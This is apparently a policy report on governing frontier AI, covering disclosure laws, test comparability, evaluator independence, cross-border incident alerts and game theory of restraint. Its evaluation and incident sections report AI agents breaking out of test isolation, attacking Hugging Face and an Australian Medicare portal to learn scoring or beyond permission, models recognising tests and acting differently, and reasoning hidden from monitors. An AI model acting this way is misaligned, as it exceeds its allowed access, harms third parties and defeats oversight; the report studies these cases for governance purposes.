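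AI developers could respond in the same way, by writing better documents about the same models. The law firm Akerman describes the published-framework approach as "buyer beware" and notes that New York, like California, has no clear way to verify that developers follow their own plans. Illinois added its audits for this reason. New York had an audit requirement too, until lawmakers removed it during negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

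The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems right, but mainly because publication makes other remedies possible. Courts can hold a company to a plan only if it has written one, and auditors need a written plan to check the company against. It is too early to tell whether the laws have made any developer hold back a model, since California's is less than a year old and Europe's has been enforceable for four months.

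### One report for several governments

Even if all three premises hold, each government may still ask for the information in its own way. A developer could have to report one hacking test six times, under different definitions and deadlines. Safety staff would spend time reformatting results, and the reports might not match.

This problem has turned out smaller within the United States than companies feared, and the larger differences are between countries. Dunne (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as apparently coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks.

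A *common report* would give every regulator the same core document. Drug companies used to assemble separate dossiers for Europe, Japan and the United States from largely the same studies. In 2000 the three regions agreed on a Common Technical Document with five parts. Four are the same everywhere, and one covers local requirements. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

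For the hacking model, the shared core could state which version the developer tested, what the tasks were, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, how it scored with and without safeguards, how humans did on the same tasks, and why the developer went ahead. Local annexes could contain California's list of intended uses or the EU's six-month outlook. METR (2025) has already put a template for a framework and model report into the public domain, and a later version marks which clauses come from the EU's Code. The OECD's questionnaire draws on a wider membership but would need a section on individual models.

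*Mutual recognition* means that one regulator accepts what a developer has prepared for another. California already allows a narrow form of it. The state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and developers can then satisfy California's rule by complying with the federal one.

California could accept a redacted copy of the EU's Model Report, which contains far more than SB 53 requires, but a Californian summary wouldn't give the AI Office enough information to do its job. Governments would also have to agree on a deadline, since a report sent to the AI Office three weeks after a model's release would be late in California. If every regulator had to accept every other's form, developers would file wherever the questions were easiest, unless all the forms had to include the same minimum core of disclosures.

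Governments can adopt a shared format more easily than a shared law. The signers of the Paris Call have promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and the United States could adopt the same format without accepting the AI Act. A shared format could also include Chinese developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI as signatories, but Beijing could add the core's hacking tests to its own filings without accepting anyone else's rules.

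## Whether disclosures can be trusted and compared

A shared disclosure form would put developers' test results side by side, but readers could compare the numbers only if the developers had tested in the same way. A claim that a model "solves 60% of hacking tasks" depends on choices about how to test, and two honest testers can differ on every one.

### How a test becomes a claim

To find out whether a model can break into company networks, testers first choose tasks that resemble real attacks, perhaps on 100 simulated networks. They decide which version of the model to test, whether to switch off its safeguards and which tools to give it. Then they try to draw out its full ability, for example by rewriting the instructions or letting it reason for longer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI tests, tracks eight such choices, including whether several copies of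 the model work together. Scoring is easy when the model has to retrieve a hidden file, but grading a written plan is harder. Finally, someone has to judge whether the score means the model is dangerous.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and better tools raise this to 35%. If testers count a task as solved when at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance per attempt.

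| Tools | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (*p* = 20%) | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| Better (*p* = 35%) | 35% | 88% | 99% |

If the developer treats a score of 50% as dangerous, a tester who allows one attempt would clear the model, while a tester who allows five would not. The table probably exaggerates the effect of repetition, because real tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solved the same 20 tasks and always failed the other 80 would score 20% no matter how many attempts it was allowed.

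How many attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. The success rate over ten attempts is relevant for a criminal who can keep trying unnoticed, but only the first attempt counts if a single failure would expose them. A useful disclosure therefore gives the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts and the tools the model could use.

The scoring rule can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. When the organisation that developed the test required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

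The final judgment requires a baseline for the score. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model outscored the experts on three of six tests and came close on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Errors in this process are more likely to understate a danger than to overstate it. A model that builds a working attack has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have run out of time or ideas. Time is often short. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes testers working under intense pressure from commercial release schedules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current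 tests cannot rule out a harmful ability.

### What audits of company disclosures have found

Reed and colleagues used that checklist to assess three model reports from spring 2025, covering o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They chose unusually detailed reports, so the average report is probably worse. At least one of the three met 16 of 23 criteria fully or in part. But none fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's ability, and none specified a result that would have proved its conclusions wrong. An outsider could not have worked out how much the scores would have changed with more attempts or better tools.

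The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies in less depth. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell to 41 from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect a stricter test, since the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Cooperation also fell, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

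The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, partly by disclosing its data sources and energy use, which is useful to customers but reveals little about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

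All of this evidence predates California's disclosure law and the EU's enforcement powers. It also covers only public information, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately. A company's public score could therefore fall even as regulators learn more. Complete documentation also doesn't prove that a test was rigorous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present test results, warns that developers could pass off a high completeness score as evidence of rigor.

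Companies' safety frameworks fare worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from what companies choose to promise, though a young industry was bound to do badly against such mature ones.

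Those promises also change, often without clear notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of published frameworks. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left 70% of these unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one. An AI model from the Claude family did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

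California and the EU both require developers to justify revisions, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes requiring one. This would take very little work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its main policy that show each change to the text.

### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and better reporting cannot fix a test if the model behaves differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

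The 96% figure does not mean that the model was sure, or that it changed its behaviour in 96% of cases. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a narrower measure from Anthropic. In 43% of transcripts from the company's automated audit, internal signs of test awareness appeared to shape a specific choice by Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests and count different things. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

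Test awareness could even make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

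Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better in such tests, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the cause was improved training or the models recognising the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, testers will see it misbehave about 14 times and report a rate of 1.4%. In ordinary use, where it rarely suspects a test, the true rate could be close to 10%. Splitting the results by whether the model suspected a test would reveal the difference, but only 40 runs would be free of suspicion. Four failures in 40 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 23%.

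Test awareness therefore undermines some disclosures much more than others. A high score for hacking is still reliable, because a model cannot fake a working attack. A low score is weaker evidence, since the model might have held back, and a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker still. The 96% finding means that developers should publish how often a model suspected a test, with separate results for runs in which it did and did not. It does not show that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous or that Anthropic misreported anything.

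Even those figures may become less reliable. Testers learn about a model's suspicions partly from its written reasoning, and AISI found that models can do more and more without writing their reasoning down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model that AISI tested managed only six-minute problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

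### Who should do the testing

Developers run most tests on their own models, and outsiders can check them in three ways.

| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Often early versions with safeguards off, if the developer agrees | Takes no fee from the developer, but needs its cooperation and serves one state | Can use classified information; may withhold results from the public and other states |
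| Private outside evaluator | Whatever the agreement allows | Separate from the developer, but may want its fees or future access | The developer often controls what the evaluator can publish |
| Embedded examiner | Close to an employee's, including training and internal decisions | Weak if the developer pays | Sees the most trade secrets; no standard yet for what to report |

Government institutes can compare a model's abilities with what security agencies know about real attackers. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But AISI cannot require developers to submit models. In September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Institutes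 can also be secretive. AISI's December results include a model it calls only DERWENT, without naming the developer.

Private evaluators can work for several companies and build up expertise that a small government may lack, but the developer sets the terms of their work. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

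An embedded examiner should be able to do better by watching a model being built and talking to the staff who build it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards exist for what examiners may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. American bank supervision is one example of pooled funding. Federal examiners work inside the largest national banks, but the government employs them and fees from all the supervised banks fund their agency.

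Giving auditors more access doesn't always improve an audit enough to justify revealing more trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their access, data and computing power. Access to a model's internals was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped one answer for another. Additional queries and computing power mattered more than such access for measuring bias between two groups. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. They still suggest that governments should decide what an audit is for before they negotiate over access.

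Embedded examiners paid from a common fund look like the best way to check a single developer's disclosures. They would reassure a foreign government less, because it would have to trust examiners it did not choose. A government needs its own institute, or one it trusts, to repeat the most important tests.

### Testing together and assessing the science

Ten founding members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for this purpose in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

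The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, languages and made-up answers. In the second, nine members, without the United States, gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, from Farsi to Kiswahili. The strength of the safeguards and how closely AI graders agreed with human graders both varied with the language and the type of harm. A developer that tests only in English could therefore honestly report safeguards that work less well in other languages.

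The third exercise covered risks from AI agents, including data leaks, fraud and hacking. Participants concentrated on how to run such tests, because the methods were too new for the scores to mean much. Members also cooperate in pairs, as when AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed in May 2026 to work together on good testing practice and share research. The Paris Call's shared repository will need common methods of this kind if its entries are to be comparable.

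The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses published evidence instead of testing models. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to it. The 2026 edition warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can use it more easily.

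The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has a wider political base than the network and includes both American and Chinese scientists. Each year it must summarise existing research on non-military AI, without prescribing policy. It cannot demand access to models or unpublished test results, so it depends on what developers and national institutes choose to release.

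## Warning other countries about AI incidents

*Incident notification* is a duty or promise to warn others quickly of a serious AI failure or misuse. It concerns what a model has already done or is still doing, unlike test results, which help a government judge what a model might do.

A workable promise specifies six things. A developer might promise that if its model breaks into a power company's network (the *trigger*), the developer (the *sender*) will tell the company and the national cybersecurity agency (the *receivers*) within 24 hours of finding out (the *deadline*). The developer would report the time of the break-in, the systems affected and the internet addresses the traffic came from (the *content*). The agency could share this information with other power companies but not use it to fine the developer (the *permitted use*). Because the 24 hours start when the developer finds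 out, a developer that reads its logs once a quarter could report a break-in three months later and still meet the deadline.

### The deadlines in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Rule | Trigger | Receiver | First report due |
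|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | Same | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | Same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |
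| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar list to California's | The state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

New York and California both require developers to report only a narrow range of incidents, although New York's rules look much stricter. California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was harmed, the developer would have to report the theft to the EU within five days but would not have to report it to California.

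Short deadlines also produce poor reports. After two days, a developer may know little except that its model was involved. The EU's code therefore accepts a rough first report, followed by updates at least every four weeks while the incident lasts and a final report within 60 days of its end.

Under all three sets of rules, the warning goes to a regulator. None of them requires the regulator to alert a foreign government, or the developer to alert the organisation that its model attacked. The Paris Call's promise to share information about serious incidents could fill that gap, but it has no deadline, and China and the United States did not sign the Call.

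### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have instead agreed on a channel of their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national-security events. Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and the Americans kept chip controls out of the talks. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

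On 25 September, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. Expectations for the leaders' summit that week had been low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes President Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too.

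*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements and shows that they are nearly identical. The United States refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China refers to AI. The United States promises the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promises it "in November". Both call it the "next" exchange because the first had already taken place, at least by China's count. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated a session at the September trade talks as the first AI dialogue.

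China also announced that the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI safety agreement, but an incident involving a military AI system could plausibly fall under either.

On 10 November, Bessent explained part of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected it to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release, and wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list these subjects. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had given a date for the dialogue or said who would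 staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what either side should do after an alert.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but didn't publicly answer any of this. The full Chinese readout, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI only twice and never mentions the dialogue or the channel. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump calls for stronger cooperation in several areas, including "super intelligence". Bessent's account of the meeting, which AsiaOne carried, was about human involvement in military decisions. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November session took place or that the channel had opened. Officials may have met privately, but an alert system can't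 reassure anyone until someone confirms that it is working.

Several headlines reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but added that "we didn't get into the definition". The Chinese readout contains no such agreement. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promotes a separate interview with Fox News rather than a list of agreed terms. The guardrails are therefore best treated as Trump's description of a conversation. On the same trip, he also opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The channel has a firmer basis, since both governments announced it in writing.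 The two leaders are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What earlier warning systems required

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter link, set up after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that required each to keep its end of the link working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its leader. The memorandum did not define an emergency or require either government to send a message.

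American and Soviet leaders used their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that American aircraft were heading for the area only to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

The hotline worked without a threshold, so the US-China agreement's lack of a threshold may matter less than its lack of staff. A warning can fail if it doesn't reach the right people. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

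The American and Soviet navies agreed on more detailed rules in 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks. Their Incidents at Sea agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks and signal what they were about to do. Each navy would normally broadcast a warning three to five days before any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides also exchanged information after collisions and agreed to meet every year to review the rules. Serious incidents became much rarer, though better relations in the 1970s probably helped. The agreement could not prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to drive them out of waters the Soviet Union claimed.

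Neither arrangement covered accidents that spread to third countries. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it took effect in October. The convention requires a state to notify any country an accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and to give the agency the details.

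| Part | Hotline (1963) | Incidents at Sea (1972) | Nuclear accidents (1986) | US-China AI channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any emergency the leaders choose | Dangerous exercises; collisions | A radioactive release that could matter to another state's safety | "Incidents", with no definition |
| Sender | Head of government | The navy concerned | The state responsible for the facility | Either government; no office named |
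| Receiver | The other head of government | Ships in the area; the other navy | States at risk; the IAEA | The other government; no office named |
| Deadline | Prompt delivery of whatever is sent | Three to five days before an exercise | "Forthwith" | Prompt, according to Bessent |
| Content | Free | The planned danger, or the facts of a collision | What happened, when and where; later the cause and likely spread | Not stated |
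| Permitted use | Not stated | Yearly review | Unrestricted, unless the sender gave it in confidence | Not stated |

States have a mixed record under the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan sent information to the IAEA, which passed it on, though critics found the information slow and incomplete. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that had most likely come from the southern Urals. Russia denied that its plants were the source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

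In both 1986 and 2017, neighbouring countries found out without being warned because they could measure the radiation that drifted across their borders. An AI incident may leave traces only in the records of the developer and the victim, and the victim may mistake it for ordinary hacking. A duty to warn therefore matters more for AI than for reactors, but is also easier to evade.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

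METR investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026 and found that in July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated for a hacking evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them.

Hugging Face needed to be warned first, within hours of OpenAI discovering the attack. OpenAI could have told it which addresses and accounts the agents were using, and that the attackers were hundreds of automated agents looking for scoring information rather than criminals looking for money. Hugging Face could then have found the other intrusions faster and known whom to call to have the agents switched off, though the warning would not have stopped the first intrusion.

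The US government and other AI developers needed to know about the attack within a day or two, because any company running similar tests might have had the same weakness in its isolation. European governments needed to know next. Hugging Face has a large presence in France, and people everywhere download models from it, so foreign cybersecurity agencies had reason to ask whether the agents had altered any files. But EU lawmakers learned of the attack from a company blog post.

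The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks seems to fit this case, but OpenAI could argue that the code did not apply if the agents ran on a model it had not yet put on the European market. California's law did not cover the attack. It is harder to say whether the United States should have told China, because the break-in did not clearly threaten China's national security.

The answer would be much clearer if the same agents had escaped into the network of a Chinese ministry. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers working from American computers. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the United States or China could mistake a technical event for an attack because they share no criteria for reporting or responding to incidents. A message identifying the intrusion as a runaway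 test would serve the same purpose as Johnson's message about the aircraft.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was smaller, and the warning came much later. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

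The agency that runs the portal and Australia's national cybersecurity centre should have been the first to hear, within a day or so of OpenAI's discovery. They could then have fixed the weakness in June and examined their logs while the evidence was fresh. For about three months, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. Australian officials also had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the model had accessed, which an early warning would have let them check.

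A deadline would have helped only if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September. If it discovered the breach late, the remedy is a duty to monitor agents during tests and review their logs promptly. No reporting rule in force in June clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. A channel reserved for national-security events would probably not have covered it either, since the damage was minor. A better trigger for notification would be any unauthorised entry by an AI system into a foreign government's computers, whatever the harm. Such entry is easy to recognise, and a state has good reason to want to know about it even when nothing of value is lost.

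### Why a warning may not be sent, or believed

Warning another country about an AI incident can expose a security weakness. If an American model escaped through an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, a full account would reveal the flaw to Chinese intelligence. Each side has reason to suspect the other of exploiting such flaws. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own operations.

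A country could warn others in two stages. The first message would state what happened, whether the model was still active and how to recognise its traffic. The second would explain the method the model used, once a repair existed. This resembles the limited exchange of technical information that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests as a starting point, according to EconoTimes. The drawback is that after the first message, the receiving country can disconnect a threatened system but can't yet repair it. Where attackers are already using the flaw, withholding the details protects little, and the warning country should send them at once.

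The receiver may also suspect a lie, because a government caught spying might claim that its test got out of control. The sender can help by including facts that the receiver can check against its own records, such as the times of each intrusion and the addresses involved. It could also announce when it will shut the agents down. If the traffic stops on time, that shows the sender controls the agents, but not that the attack was an accident. Governments sometimes refuse calls regardless of the message. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Channels therefore need regular tests and staff who already know each other.

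The hardest problem is getting developers and governments to report incidents at all. A developer that reports one risks fines, lawsuits and bad press, and a government may prefer to say nothing about a model its intelligence agencies use. Aviation offers a partial remedy. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. AI regulators could offer similar leniency to developers that report promptly, while punishing concealment severely. But leniency would do little to persuade a government to admit to a secret operation.

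Countries harmed by an AI incident can make it harder to conceal if they can ask questions. Bessent describes each country reporting incidents that involve its own models, so the side with the most to hide decides whether to disclose them. The 1986 convention also requires a state that has reported an accident to answer affected states' requests for further information, as far as is reasonably practicable. The US-China channel could go further and let either side ask whether an intrusion came from the other's AI systems before the other has admitted anything. A false denial would carry some risk, because investigators or a whistleblower might later expose it.

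## Why rival states find restraint hard to agree on

A government that reports an AI incident gives away some information, but one that restrains its developers may also give up a lead, without knowing whether its rival will restrain its own. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can help explain when restraint is still worthwhile.

### Two versions of the race

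Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The invented numbers below give the payoff to one government.

| Its choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is very valuable | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning alone is also dangerous | 2 | 1 |

In a simple model, two rival governments each choose between racing ahead on AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

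If a lone racer gets only 2, perhaps because it might lose control of its own model, the governments are in an *assurance game*, where each prefers to restrain if it expects the other to. When the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore worth more when *p* is above 50%. Talks and visible precautions can help by raising each side's estimate of *p*.

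Restraint is also possible in the prisoner's dilemma if the governments play it repeatedly. Suppose they value a payoff in the next round at 80% of the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.8), and that both race forever once either catches the other cheating. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 to each government. A government that cheats for *n* rounds before its rival notices gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, which is worth 20 − 15 × 0.8ⁿ in total.

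| Rounds of cheating before detection | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 15 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 15 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 15 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 15 |

Restraint therefore holds if the rival catches cheating within four rounds, but fails if detection takes five. If a round lasts three months, inspectors have a year to find a secret training run. More patient governments, with a discount factor of 0.9, could maintain restraint even if detection took ten rounds.

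This assumes that a cheater falls back into an even race once its rival finds out. That may not hold for AI, because a model that helps build its successor could make a head start last. If the cheater still got 3 a round after detection, it would do better by cheating than by showing restraint, however quickly the rival noticed.

Accidents are another problem because they can look like cheating. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from the Second World War, when Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A runaway AI agent could undermine an agreement in the same way, so the parties would need time to investigate before retaliating.

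### Which game Washington and Beijing think they are playing

President Trump usually describes AI as a race with a very large prize. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes reports, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI but said the technology's harmful elements needed careful management. Earlier that month, Reuters had quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. These statements are compatible if he would accept limits that only slightly reduce the American lead.

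President Xi's public statements fit the assurance game better. In Washington in September, he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes reports that he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, and that in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. But such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. China has not signed either of the autumn's calls for stricter control of frontier models.

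Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. They may also value restraint differently. In the table, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, but freezing AI development today would leave the United States ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint were worth only 0.5 to China, it would race even if it trusted the Americans completely. Salib wants Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a deal. In the game, this threat would work by making the race worth less to China than restraint. It could also convince Beijing that Washington wants to win.

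NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, is more pessimistic. It cites the strategist Colin Gray and ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It also warns that Washington tends to keep honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If the paper is right about hostile states, better monitoring would not produce a deal. But the United States and the Soviet Union were also hostile to each other when they agreed to limit their missiles, so hostility alone does not rule out restraint.

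### The companies' call to slow down

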